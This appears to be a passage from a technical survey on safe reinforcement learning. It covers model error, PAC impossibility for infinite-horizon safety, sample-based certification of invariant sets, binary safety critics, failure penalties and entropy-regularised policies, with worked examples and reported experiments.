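### The best policy for a slightly wrong model

Training adds a further problem because it selects the policy that looks best under the model. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adapts an example from Littman and colleagues in which that policy is the worst possible one in the real system. The system starts in a safe state and can stay or leave. In reality, staying is safe forever and leaving leads to failure. In the model, two probabilities are wrong by δ: staying has a chance δ of failure at each step, and leaving has a chance δ of reaching a permanently safe state.

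| Choice | Chance of never failing, real system | Chance of never failing, model |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 100% | 0% |
| Leave | 0% | δ |

The best policy under the model is to leave at once, which is certain to fail in reality. This holds for every δ above zero, so making the model more accurate doesn't help unless the error is zero.

Whether the error matters depends on the planning horizon. With δ = 0.001, staying has a better chance of safety than leaving under the model for any horizon up to about 6,900 steps. A planner with a shorter horizon therefore correctly chooses to stay, but one whose plan must be safe at every future time wrongly chooses to leave.

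Discounted rewards don't have this problem. For a given system and discount factor, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in reality. But Alur and colleagues prove that designers can't, in general, get this robustness by translating the safety requirement into a discounted reward. Whatever reward and discount factor the designer fixes in advance, even if the reward depends on the whole history, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest reward suboptimal for safety. A long-run average reward can express safety exactly, as with the average cost discussed earlier, but it is just as sensitive to model errors as safety itself.

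### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A learner could try to avoid the problem by collecting more data. The usual standard for such a learner is a PAC guarantee. In Alur and colleagues' version, the algorithm outputs a policy after each sample. With probability at least 1 − p, all but at most N of these policies must come within ε of the best achievable chance of success. N can depend on p, ε, the size of the system and the size of the specification, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety.

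The proof compares two systems, which we can picture as a robot that starts in room A and can either stay there or move permanently to room B. In system 1, room A is perfectly safe, but room B has a chance δ of failure at each step. System 2 reverses these risks. A policy that is good in system 1 must be very likely to stay in room A forever, so it is just as likely to fail in system 2. No policy comes within ε of the best in both systems if ε is below one half.

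Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with 90% probability, that at most N of its policies are bad. If δ is small enough, its first 2N + 1 samples contain no failure with probability at least 90%. For N equal to one million, a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. In each system, there is at least an 80% chance that at most N policies are bad and the learner sees no failure in these samples.

Without failures, the data look exactly like data from a third system in which both rooms are perfectly safe. If the algorithm runs on this third system, most of its first 2N + 1 policies must be good for system 1 with probability at least 80%. The same is true for system 2. But these two events can't both happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 160%, and the promise is therefore impossible.

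Yang, Littman and Carbin identified the objectives to which this result does not apply. As Alur and colleagues report it, a PAC algorithm exists for an objective in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid" and "eventually reach", if and only if the objective is finitary. An objective is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H steps determine whether the trajectory succeeds. "No failure for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "no failure ever" is not, because a trajectory that has been safe for H steps can still fail at the next one.

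The impossibility result concerns learning by a deadline fixed in advance. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether an algorithm without a deadline can converge to the best policy for every objective in linear temporal logic. For safety alone, in a system with finitely many states that the learner can restart at will, counting observed transitions is enough. The learner repeatedly tries every action in every reachable state, in a simulator if failures are harmful. Eventually it has seen every transition that can occur, although it cannot tell when it has reached that point. After that, only its estimates of the transition probabilities contain errors. With the correct set of transitions, the chance of staying safe forever under any fixed policy varies continuously with these probabilities, so the learned policies approach the best achievable chance.

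### What extra knowledge restores the guarantee

One solution is to know in advance which transitions are possible. The marking procedure for the viability kernel then needs no data on probabilities. In the example of the two rooms, the list of possible transitions would show which room is risky. Some run-time shields rely on this assumption, as does a PAC algorithm by Fu and Topcu for temporal-logic objectives, which Alur and colleagues cite. The list must include every transition that can occur, or a doomed state may count as safe, but including transitions that never occur only makes the result more cautious.

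A second option is to know a lower bound on the probability of every transition that can occur. The learner can then work out how many samples it needs before it can rule a transition out. If the bound is 0.001, the chance of missing a possible transition in 4,603 samples is at most 1%. For a system with 10,000 possible transitions, about 13,800 samples of each state and action are enough to see all of them with 99% probability. With a bound of one in a million, this rises to 13.8 million. Alur and colleagues note that some statistical methods for checking models give PAC guarantees of this kind, using a number of samples that depends on the smallest probability. The assumption is natural for dice or communication protocols with known error rates, but a road or a hospital has no obvious smallest probability.

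The third option is to bound how far the real system can deviate from the model at any step. Suppose the state in the doubling system actually grows by a factor of 2.1. The true kernel is then |x| ≤ 0.909, so a controller that relies on the model and lets the state reach 0.95 can no longer avoid failure. But for |x| ≤ 0.9, the model is wrong by at most 0.09, and as shown earlier, the controller can keep the state in this set despite errors of up to 0.1. From 0.9, full correction brings the real state to 0.89, so the system stays inside the set forever.

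A small model error can occur at almost every step without doing harm, while a large one that occurs once in a billion steps can break the guarantee. For safety at all future times, the largest possible error therefore matters more than the typical one. Standard measures of model quality, such as average prediction error on test data, give little information about the largest error.

### Certifying safety for all time from samples

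A designer who knows the range of the disturbances, but not their distribution, can combine the worst-case approach with data. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume that the next state is a known, continuous function of the current state and a random disturbance, with the controller already included in the function. Disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same unknown distribution. Their known range must be closed and bounded, and every part of it, however small, must have a positive probability.

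Under these assumptions, they prove that some state in a compact safe region has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set. If the region contains such a set, a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. For the other direction, let S be the set of states with the highest chance, m, of staying safe forever. From a state in S, the average of this chance over the possible next states must also be m. No state has a chance above m, so the next state must be in S with probability one.

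So S is absorbing, and we still need to show that no disturbance at all can lead out of it. If one did, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together these would have positive probability, which contradicts S being absorbing. S is therefore a robust invariant set.

This replaces a question about unknown probabilities with one about worst cases, which the designer can answer using only the dynamics and the range. If no robust invariant set exists, collecting data is pointless because failure is certain from every state.

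The first of the certification's two stages finds a robust invariant set S without using any samples. It searches for a function v that is negative outside the safe region and satisfies the control barrier function condition under every disturbance, so the system can never leave the set where v ≥ 0.

The second stage finds states outside S from which the system is likely to reach S safely. It searches for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by at least a factor g > 1 at each step until the system enters S. Let H be an upper bound on h in the part of the safe region outside S. If h starts at β or more, the system must enter S within K steps, where K is log(H/β)/log g rounded down, plus 1, because otherwise h would exceed H.

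Requiring this growth for every possible disturbance would often leave no suitable h. Wu and colleagues therefore require it only for M sampled disturbances. They use a standard result on optimisation with sampled constraints, which applies when h is a weighted sum of m fixed functions. If

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m),

then with confidence 1 − η, a new disturbance satisfies the growth condition with probability at least 1 − ε. The system then reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. Once it is in S the risk is zero, so this is also a lower bound on the chance of staying safe forever. The risk still compounds, but only over the K steps before arrival.

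In the experiments, v and h are polynomials, and the method requires one more weight in the formula for M. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. With ε = 0.03 and a confidence of 99.9%, the method needs 1,528 samples.

The first example is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1 but is usually close to 0. In the worst case, d = 1, the distance doesn't grow as long as r² ≤ 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set is a disc that covers 10% of the safe region. A worst-case version of the second stage can't enlarge this set, because no larger set is safe in the worst case. With samples, the method certifies 43% of the region as staying safe forever with probability at least 80%.

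For five of the nine test systems, the table shows the share of the safe region that each method certifies, averaged over three runs.

| System | Robust invariant set alone | Worst-case second stage | Sampled, at least 80% safe forever | Sampled, at least 50% safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a disc | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 30% | 30% | 57% | 64% |
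| Jet engine model | 65% | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| Six-variable system | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

The average computing time for the sampled method ranged from 23 seconds to 16 minutes across the nine systems. The method doesn't need the largest robust invariant set to work well. In one run on the two-species model, Wu and colleagues replaced a set covering 66% of the safe region with one covering 12%. The largest region they could certify shrank only from 94% to 89%, although the probability bounds may be weaker when the system takes longer to reach the smaller set.

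An earlier method by Wu and others certifies almost the whole disc in the first example, but only for a finite time. Its bound after N steps is 0.97^N, which is below 5% after 100 steps. For a starting point 0.45 from the centre, the new method's bound is 94% for all time.

Even this bound is very conservative. From 0.45, the point moves outwards only if d exceeds 0.83, almost 12 standard deviations from its mean, so the real risk is negligible. The bound is low because a moderate number of samples can't rule out rare disturbances. For states outside S, it can never exceed 1 − ε. Lowering ε to 0.001 in this example would take about 45,800 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation. In tests on the disc, more samples also shrank the largest region the method could certify. An 80% or even 97% chance of never failing may be acceptable for a cheap device, but for most safety-critical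 systems the robust invariant set is the more useful part of the result.

In simulations of the two-species model, the growth condition held with a probability above 99.6% at every sampled state, compared with the guaranteed 97%. The runs were 1,000 steps long, so they could confirm the bound only for that period. Beyond it, the guarantee depends on S, and therefore on the assumed dynamics and range of disturbances. If a disturbance can fall outside that range, even very rarely, the system may leave S, and the argument no longer bounds the probability of failure.

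### Invariant sets learned from data

Wu's method requires knowing the dynamics in advance. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn the dynamics from recorded transitions, but consider only a finite horizon. They look for a set from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This objective depends on only finitely many steps, so the impossibility result for safety at all future times doesn't rule out a guarantee.

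They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which a known list of features describes each state and action, and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The state itself can still change nonlinearly. Under this assumption, the expected value of any function of the next state is also a weighted sum of the features, so ordinary least-squares regression can estimate it, even for states and actions that the data don't contain.

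To test a proposed set, the algorithm works backwards from step N, where the value is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. At each earlier step, it estimates the chance of staying inside until step N after each action. It subtracts an allowance for estimation error, which is larger where data are scarce, and keeps the value of the best action. States whose final value is at least 1 − ε pass. Like the marking procedure, the algorithm starts with the whole safe region and removes states until nothing changes.

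The resulting set is only a candidate, because the statistical guarantee applies to a set chosen before the data were collected, whereas the search picks a set that looks good on these data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect fresh, independent data and run the test once more on the candidate. If every state passes, the set has the required property with the stated confidence. A designer who tests a series of candidates on the same fresh data loses this guarantee, because later candidates depend on earlier results.

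After N steps, the system is still in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, and if it is, the same guarantee applies to the next N steps. After k rounds, the lower bound on the probability is therefore (1 − ε)^k. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, it falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps. A smaller positive ε only slows this decline.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the approach on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed limits. They trained two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with a filter that allowed only actions that were safe according to the learned set, and 30 times each without it.

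| Algorithm | Filter | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | Yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | No | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | Yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The filter prevented violations during the 4,000 training steps. All 30 runs were safe, but at 95% confidence that is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10% per run. The results also don't test the theory, because the researchers tuned the allowance for estimation error by hand and because a linear Markov decision process with 108 features can't exactly represent the car's deterministic motion. In such a process, every distribution of the next state is a combination of the same 108 measures, but a deterministic system that can reach infinitely many different next states needs infinitely many measures. The learned model was therefore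 wrong by an unknown amount, and the confidence bounds for the set don't cover that error.

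## Learning the safe or unsafe label without discounting

An agent can also learn from experience which actions are safe, without a model of the world. Because critics with finite accuracy do not preserve persistent safety, Castellano and colleagues drop the discount factor and the numerical safety value, and train a critic that only labels each action safe or unsafe.

### The binary equation and its solutions

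In this setting, the current state and action determine the next state. States can vary continuously, but the controller has only finitely many actions. The learner observes whether a state is a failure, but not how close it is to one.

Let B(x, u) be +1 if the system can stay safe forever after action u in state x, and −1 if it cannot. If the margin l(x) is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it, the labels satisfy

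B(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u' of B(f(x, u), u') }.

As in the four-state example, this equation can have several solutions. For any solution, let C be the set of states with at least one action labeled "safe". Castellano and colleagues prove that, unless every label is "unsafe", C is a control invariant set without failure states, and the system cannot enter C from outside. Any policy that takes only actions labeled "safe", even if it chooses among them at random, keeps the system in C forever.

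C is control invariant for the same reason that the level sets of the safety value are. If B(x, u) = +1, both terms on the right must be +1, so x is not a failure state and the next state is also in C.

To prove that the system cannot enter C, suppose that x is outside C and is not a failure, but some action leads from x into C. Both terms on the right are then +1, so B(x, u) = +1 and x belongs to C, a contradiction. This argument doesn't cover failure states, where l(x) = −1. If a car could drive through a wall and continue on the other side, it could enter C that way. This cannot happen in the experiments because a failure ends the episode.

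Castellano and colleagues call the labelling "everything is unsafe" spurious, although it is the correct answer for a system with an empty viability kernel.

### Maximal sets that miss part of the kernel

The set C is maximal in that it includes every state that can reach C without failing. It can still miss safe states that cannot reach C. In the four-state example, A and B cannot reach each other, so a solution can include either one alone.

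How much of the kernel a solution can miss depends on how freely the controller can steer the system. In the doubling system x' = 2x + u, suppose u can take any value from −1 to 1. Every state strictly between −1 and 1 can reach 0, and from 0 the system can reach any state in the kernel in one step. A solution that labels at least one state safe must therefore label the whole kernel safe, except possibly the endpoints −1 and 1.

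Now suppose the controller can choose only −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1. The kernel is still |x| ≤ 1, but one solution labels as safe only the fractions in it whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8. Doubling such a fraction and adding a multiple of 1/2 gives another such fraction, while doing the same to any other number never does. The system could alternate between 1/3 and −1/3 forever, yet this solution labels both unsafe, along with almost every other state in the kernel. The theorem doesn't exclude this solution, although a neural network could hardly learn it.

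Maximality can also leave no room for error. The set |x| ≤ 0.95 is control invariant and absorbs errors of up to 0.05, but when u can take any value from −1 to 1, it is not the safe set of any solution, because the system can enter it from 0.97. Every solution other than "everything is unsafe" then extends to the edge of the kernel, where even the smallest error can lead to failure.

### The learning algorithm

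The critic is a neural network that takes a state and gives each action a score between 0 and 1. In the sign convention used here, a score above 1/2 means safe. The designer provides some initial safe data, such as states and actions near a balance point or from the trajectories of a trusted policy. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit the network to the initial safe data.
2. Run several episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe, and store every transition.
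3. Compute a new label for each stored transition from the right-hand side of the equation. The label is "unsafe" if the state is a failure or if the network labels every action at the next state unsafe.
4. Train the network on the initial safe data and the transitions with an unsafe label until it reproduces all these labels.
5. Recompute the labels with the changed network. If it no longer reproduces them all, train it again. Otherwise, collect more episodes.

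Castellano and colleagues found that the initial safe data help prevent the network from labelling everything unsafe. The spurious solution labels every action unsafe, so a network that labels even one action safe has not learned it.

The training set leaves out transitions whose new label is "safe", so the network can label a safe action unsafe and still pass the check in step 5. This can make the critic too conservative, but it doesn't affect the safety guarantee. The proof of invariance requires only that B(x, u) be −1 whenever the right-hand side of the equation is −1. Any labelling that meets this condition at every state and action gives a control invariant set, though the set may be a smaller one, such as |x| ≤ 0.95.

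### The pendulum experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, which had to stay above the horizontal. The state was the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the controller could choose among five equally spaced torques. The initial safe data came from a small grid around the upright position. An episode ended when the pendulum reached the horizontal or after 200 steps, and the program retrained the network every ten episodes.

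The baseline was the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.9999. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. They then tested the baseline with several thresholds, and the agent chose at random among the actions whose value reached the threshold.

The binary critic led to fewer failures during training than the baseline. Its policy then had a perfect safety rate according to the paper's text, and an "almost perfect" one according to a figure caption. The baseline was fully safe only at high thresholds, where its actions were less varied. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if the policy allows one action and about 1.61 if it chooses equally among all five. Variety matters because a critic that allows few actions leaves few ways to pursue a task.

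The baseline's errors are more likely to come from imperfect training than from the discount, so these results are probably weak evidence about discounting itself. The largest possible margin is π/2, the angle between upright and horizontal. By the bound derived earlier, exact discounted values at γ = 0.9999 correctly label every state that must fail within 200 steps, as long as each failure is recorded at least 0.032 radians (1.8 degrees) past the horizontal. A falling pendulum could easily move that far past it in one step.

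The methods also explored differently. The binary critic's policy avoided every action labeled unsafe. By the published formula, the baseline's exploration factor started at 0.95 and fell only to 0.57. If this factor was the probability of taking a random action, as is usual, random actions alone could explain many of the baseline's failures during training. Training episodes also started from states from which the system could in fact stay safe, which a learner in an unknown system could not arrange.

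### Is the critic correct by design?

Castellano and colleagues describe their critics as correct by design. The theorem supports this only if the labels satisfy the equation at every state and action, but the algorithm checks a finite number of transitions.

Suppose a critic for the doubling system labels the states with |x| ≤ 1.001 safe. From any state in this set with |x| > 1.0005, even full correction leads out of the set, so the labels violate the equation there. These states make up only 0.05% of the set, and there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 1,000 states from the set would include none of them. Yet failure is unavoidable from every state with 1 < |x| ≤ 1.001, and the critic's labels allow the system to enter these states from the kernel.

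The algorithm is more likely than a random check to find this error, because episodes that enter the strip end in failure if they run long enough, and relabelling then corrects the states along the way. But as the strip shrinks, fewer episodes enter it, and those that do take longer to fail. Without further assumptions, no finite number of transitions can rule out the error, so the objection to critics with finite accuracy also applies to this network.

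A network with finite accuracy can still be exactly safe. In the doubling system, its boundary can lie anywhere inside the kernel, as long as every action it labels safe leads to a state within that boundary. The hard part is proving that this one-sided condition holds between the samples.

A designer can prove this if they know how quickly nearby states can move apart. In the doubling system, the distance between two states doubles at each step if both receive the same correction. Full correction moves 0.5 to 0, so it moves every state between 0.05 and 0.95 into the set |x| ≤ 0.9. The opposite correction does the same for states between −0.95 and −0.05, and states between −0.45 and 0.45 need no correction. Three sampled states, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, are therefore enough to prove that the whole set is control invariant.

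Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, use simulated trajectories to certify whole neighbourhoods in a similar way. Their method lets the system leave the chosen set as long as it can always return within a time τ. The set therefore need not be invariant, which gives the designer more sets to choose from.

The system must also avoid failure while it is outside the set. Liu and Mallada's theorem requires only that failure within τ be avoidable from every state in the set. As stated, this condition is too weak, because a controller could still pass through the failure set and return in time. The proof works if no sequence of actions can lead from the set to failure within τ.

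### Learning from observed damage

Earlier work by the same group gives a stronger guarantee for systems with finitely many states and actions, even when transitions are random. The idea of learning safety labels under constraints that must hold with probability one goes back to *Assured RL* (2020). In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove how quickly such a learner can find every unsafe action.

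After each step, the learner observes whether damage occurred. If damage must never occur, observing it once proves that the action is unsafe. Suppose a player must find out which slot machines can cause damage. The player discards a machine the first time it causes damage, and so never discards a safe one. A machine that causes damage with probability 10% is discarded after ten pulls on average.

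Tolerating a small risk makes learning harder, because one instance of damage no longer proves that a machine is unacceptable. Suppose the player accepts machines with a damage probability of up to 10% and wants at most a 1% chance of discarding any machine whose probability is 5% or lower. By the bound of Castellano and colleagues, finding an unacceptable machine can then take about 224 pulls on average.

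Their algorithm for systems with many states, the Barrier-Learner, starts by labelling every state-action pair safe. It repeatedly picks a pair still labelled safe and samples one transition from it, which requires a simulator or some other way to start from any state. It relabels the pair unsafe if damage occurs or if every action at the next state is labelled unsafe. Like the marking procedure for the viability kernel, it never marks a safe pair as unsafe, and it ends with the largest solution instead of one that misses part of the kernel.

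If there are n state-action pairs, the expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe ones is at most

(L + 1)(n/ρ) ln(n + 1).

Here ρ is a lower bound on the probability of every transition that can occur, and L is the lag, the longest the learner may have to wait for damage from an unsafe action to appear. With 1,000 pairs, a lag of 10 and ρ = 0.01, the bound, which Castellano and colleagues call loose, is about 7.6 million samples. The expected number of times the learner tries an unsafe pair is also finite, but the learner cannot avoid damage altogether because it learns only from damage.

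This result is compatible with the theorem that safety cannot be learned from a fixed number of samples, because the bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

Castellano and colleagues also tried the approach on a simulated robot moving around an obstacle. They divided its position and heading into 3,528 grid cells and gave it eight actions. After two million episodes of learning the labels, they trained the robot to reach a goal using only actions with a safe label. In tests during this training, it reached the goal safely in all 100 runs. An ordinary learner did so in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in 49 of 100 again after 50,000. These episode counts exclude the two million used to learn the labels.

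The robot with safety labels also kept further from the obstacle, probably because an action that leads to a collision from anywhere in a grid cell is marked unsafe for the whole cell.

### Allowing a fixed amount of damage

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) allow a limited amount of damage but require the limit to hold with probability one. In their example, an agent can repeatedly take an action that earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or end the episode. With a limit of five units, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. The policy must take into account how much more damage is allowed, because one that depends only on the state would have to end the episode at once.

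If the limit of five applies instead to expected damage, the best policy that depends only on the state takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. It causes more than five units of damage in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of episodes.

To find out how much budget each action needs, let k(x, u) be the smallest budget that is certain to be enough after action u in state x. It satisfies

k(x, u) = max over possible x' of [ d(x, u, x') + min over u' of k(x', u') ],

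where d is 1 if the transition to x' can cause damage and 0 otherwise. This equation also has many solutions, since adding the same whole number to every k gives another one. Castellano and colleagues prove that repeated updates starting from zero converge to the smallest solution, which is the correct one. Starting from zero means assuming that no action needs any budget, just as the marking procedure starts by assuming that every state is safe.

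As with the viability kernel, the equation depends only on which transitions are possible. A learner given a lower bound on the probabilities of those transitions can therefore find k from finitely many samples, with any required confidence below 100%.

### Noise and larger systems

The binary critic's guarantee of invariance extends to random transitions if the worst possible next state determines each label. The training procedure already partly works this way because it keeps only transitions with an unsafe label, so one bad outcome can change an action's label. It can still miss rare bad outcomes. Castellano's publication list, which includes work from 2026, has no later paper that extends the binary critic to noise or to systems with many state variables.

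Many researchers still use discounting for learned critics. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) learns a discounted sum of rewards, with the reward designed so that safe states score above a threshold. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, trains a discounted safety critic and uses it to filter the actions of a policy that learns only from reward. It treats the critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because both discounting and approximation can make the critic wrong.

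Lee and colleagues, whose finite-horizon method needs no discount, also guard against network errors that make unsafe states look safe. They train the network on the lower of two values: the network's own estimate and the value from a simulated run of the learned policy. A state therefore gets a safe target only if both values are positive. This catches some errors that checking the network only against itself could miss, but only at the states the program samples.

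## Training a policy that stays inside the safe set

A controller also has a task, and maximizing reward often takes it close to the edge of the viability kernel. A racing car, for example, is fastest when it brakes as late as possible. To balance the task against safety, a training method can subtract a penalty for failure from the reward, constrain the policy's safety value, or combine reward and safety in a single value function. Each approach comes with a safety proof, but the proof assumes exact values and may not hold for the trained network.

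### A large enough penalty

Designers have long used failure penalties as a rule of thumb. Massiani and colleagues proved that in a deterministic system these penalties can be exact. Under the conditions below, if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised task that starts in the viability kernel stays there and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because these policies never incur it.

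The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. Suppose rewards are bounded, every doomed state fails within T steps, and the highest reward in a doomed state is R ≥ 0. A doomed state is then worth at most

R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^T,

where p is the penalty. This falls without limit as p grows, while values inside the kernel have a floor, because a safe policy never pays the penalty. For a large enough p, leaving the kernel is therefore always worse than staying.

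A robot on a high shelf shows how large p must be. Staying on the shelf earns nothing. If the robot steps off, it earns 1 on each of T steps while it falls, then breaks and pays p. Stepping off is worth (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − pγ^T, so staying is better if

p > (γ^(−T) − 1)/(1 − γ).

| Steps from leaving the shelf to failure | Penalty needed, γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 | Penalty needed, γ = 0.999 |
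|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65 | 51 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

Discounting shrinks a future penalty, so the penalty needed to deter failure grows exponentially with the time to failure. A γ closer to 1 reduces the required penalty, but if safe behaviour has a running cost, raising γ too far can increase it again, because an endless series of small costs can add up to more than the cost of a quick failure. If staying on the shelf costs 1 per step and the fall takes 10 steps, the robot needs a penalty of 4,094 at γ = 0.5, about 45 at γ = 0.93 and 1,020 at γ = 0.999.

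Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest doomed state that the designer can recognise, because an earlier penalty is discounted less. The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. They simulated a satellite that must stay between two altitudes, with γ = 0.6. When only reaching the target orbit earned a reward, any positive penalty was enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, because it could also earn that reward in doomed states. A third reward, which discouraged high speeds and thruster use, required a penalty of 136.

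Penalties work less well when the designer accepts some risk. In another example from the same paper, failing earns a reward, γ is 0.1, and the risk budget allows a 10% chance of failure. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always fails, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, so no penalty makes the policy that uses the full budget the only best one.

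### Where the penalty guarantee ends

The theorem requires a common limit T on the time to failure, which many continuous models lack. Take the doubling system x' = 2x + u with reward x. The best safe policy moves to 1 as fast as it can and stays there. From 1, a policy could instead move to 1 + ε, which earns an extra ε at the next step but makes failure unavoidable. Halving ε halves this gain and delays failure by one step, which multiplies the discounted penalty by γ.

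If γ is below 1/2, the discounted penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so no finite penalty is enough. With γ = 0.4 and a penalty of 1,000, leaving the kernel still gives a higher return at ε = 0.000001. With γ = 0.9, any penalty above 12.5 keeps the optimal policy safe. A discount factor of 0.4 would be unusual, but the threshold rises when deviations grow more slowly. If they grow by 2% per step instead of doubling, no finite penalty is enough for any γ below about 0.98.

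Massiani and colleagues reply that real systems usually fail within a bounded time, even when a convenient smooth model predicts otherwise, and suggest adjusting the model to reflect this. They prove their result only for deterministic systems, but expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if a robust version of the kernel is used.

The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and a nearly optimal one can be certain to fail. Suppose the fall takes 10 steps, γ is 0.9 and the penalty is 1,000. Stepping off then lowers the robot's value by 342. A policy that steps off with probability 1/10,000 at each step loses only 0.34 on average, yet it eventually falls with probability one. Raising the penalty tenfold increases this policy's loss, but a policy that steps off a tenth as often would still lose only about 0.34, and it too would eventually fall.

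Approximation can even make the penalty steer the agent towards failure. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can move to a safe state or to a doomed state that fails after 20 steps. The only nonzero reward is a penalty p for failing. The network can't distinguish the safe state from a similar one that fails after one step, so it gives both the average of their true values, (0 − 0.9p)/2 = −0.45p. The doomed state's value is −0.9²⁰p ≈ −0.12p, so the agent chooses it, however large p is.

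With exact values, the penalty changes only the values of states from which failure is unavoidable. When a network approximates the values, the penalty can also change those inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is large enough to make the best policy within a limited class of networks safe.

### Randomness and robustness

Some algorithms reward the policy for acting randomly. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises the task reward plus the policy's entropy multiplied by a constant α, called the temperature. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future entropy.

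This gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove a weaker result for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty limits the probability of each action that leaves the kernel to at most δ in every state of the kernel.

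Even a small δ is a problem over unlimited time. If a state has one safe and one fatal action, and the safe action's q is 10 higher, the policy picks the fatal one about once in 22,000 choices at temperature α = 1. A robot that makes this choice 50 times a second would fail after about seven minutes on average. At α = 2 and the same difference in q, it would last about three seconds, so the penalty must rise with the temperature.

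The remedy is to train a stochastic policy but always take its most likely action after training. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n. If every action that leaves the kernel has a probability below 1/n, the most likely action keeps the system inside. A finite penalty can push those probabilities below 1/n, so the resulting deterministic policy is safe forever.

Rewarding entropy also pushes the policy away from the edge of the kernel. In a state with m safe actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most ln m, which is zero if only one action is safe. The policy therefore tends to avoid states with few safe actions, and states that lead to them. On a grid with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the most likely path further from the cliff but made it longer.

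Massiani and colleagues tested whether this distance protects against disturbances. They trained SAC without noise on two simulated systems, a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, and then added random noise to the policy's most likely action. The table shows the share of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs. The noise is uniform up to the stated size, and the controls range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper.

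| Temperature α | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures greatly benefited the pendulum, but they also kept it closer to upright, while the task rewarded it for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold safely. The hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs it learned to stand still. At α = 1 it also failed in 11% of episodes without any noise. This could be because the fixed penalty had become too weak for the temperature, or because of poor training, which the researchers suspect caused the large variation between runs.

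The robustness has not been proved yet. The researchers suggest that entropy acts like a soft safety margin, and they leave identifying a kind of noise that such policies provably withstand for future work. The pendulum and hopper experiments also use continuous controls and learned networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Constraining the safety value

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess its size. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the penalty during training, raising a multiplier on the constraint for as long as the policy violates it. The constraint is usually a limit on expected cost.

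*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaced this budget with a constraint on the safety value. From every starting state where safety is possible, the policy's safety value must be at least zero. A high value at one starting state can't make up for a negative value at another, as it could under a cost budget.

A policy's feasible set is the set of states from which it never fails. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift from methods that learn the feasible set of a particular policy to methods that look for the largest one, the viability kernel. If a cautious policy defines the set, the agent can't use states that a more skilful policy could handle, which can reduce its reward.

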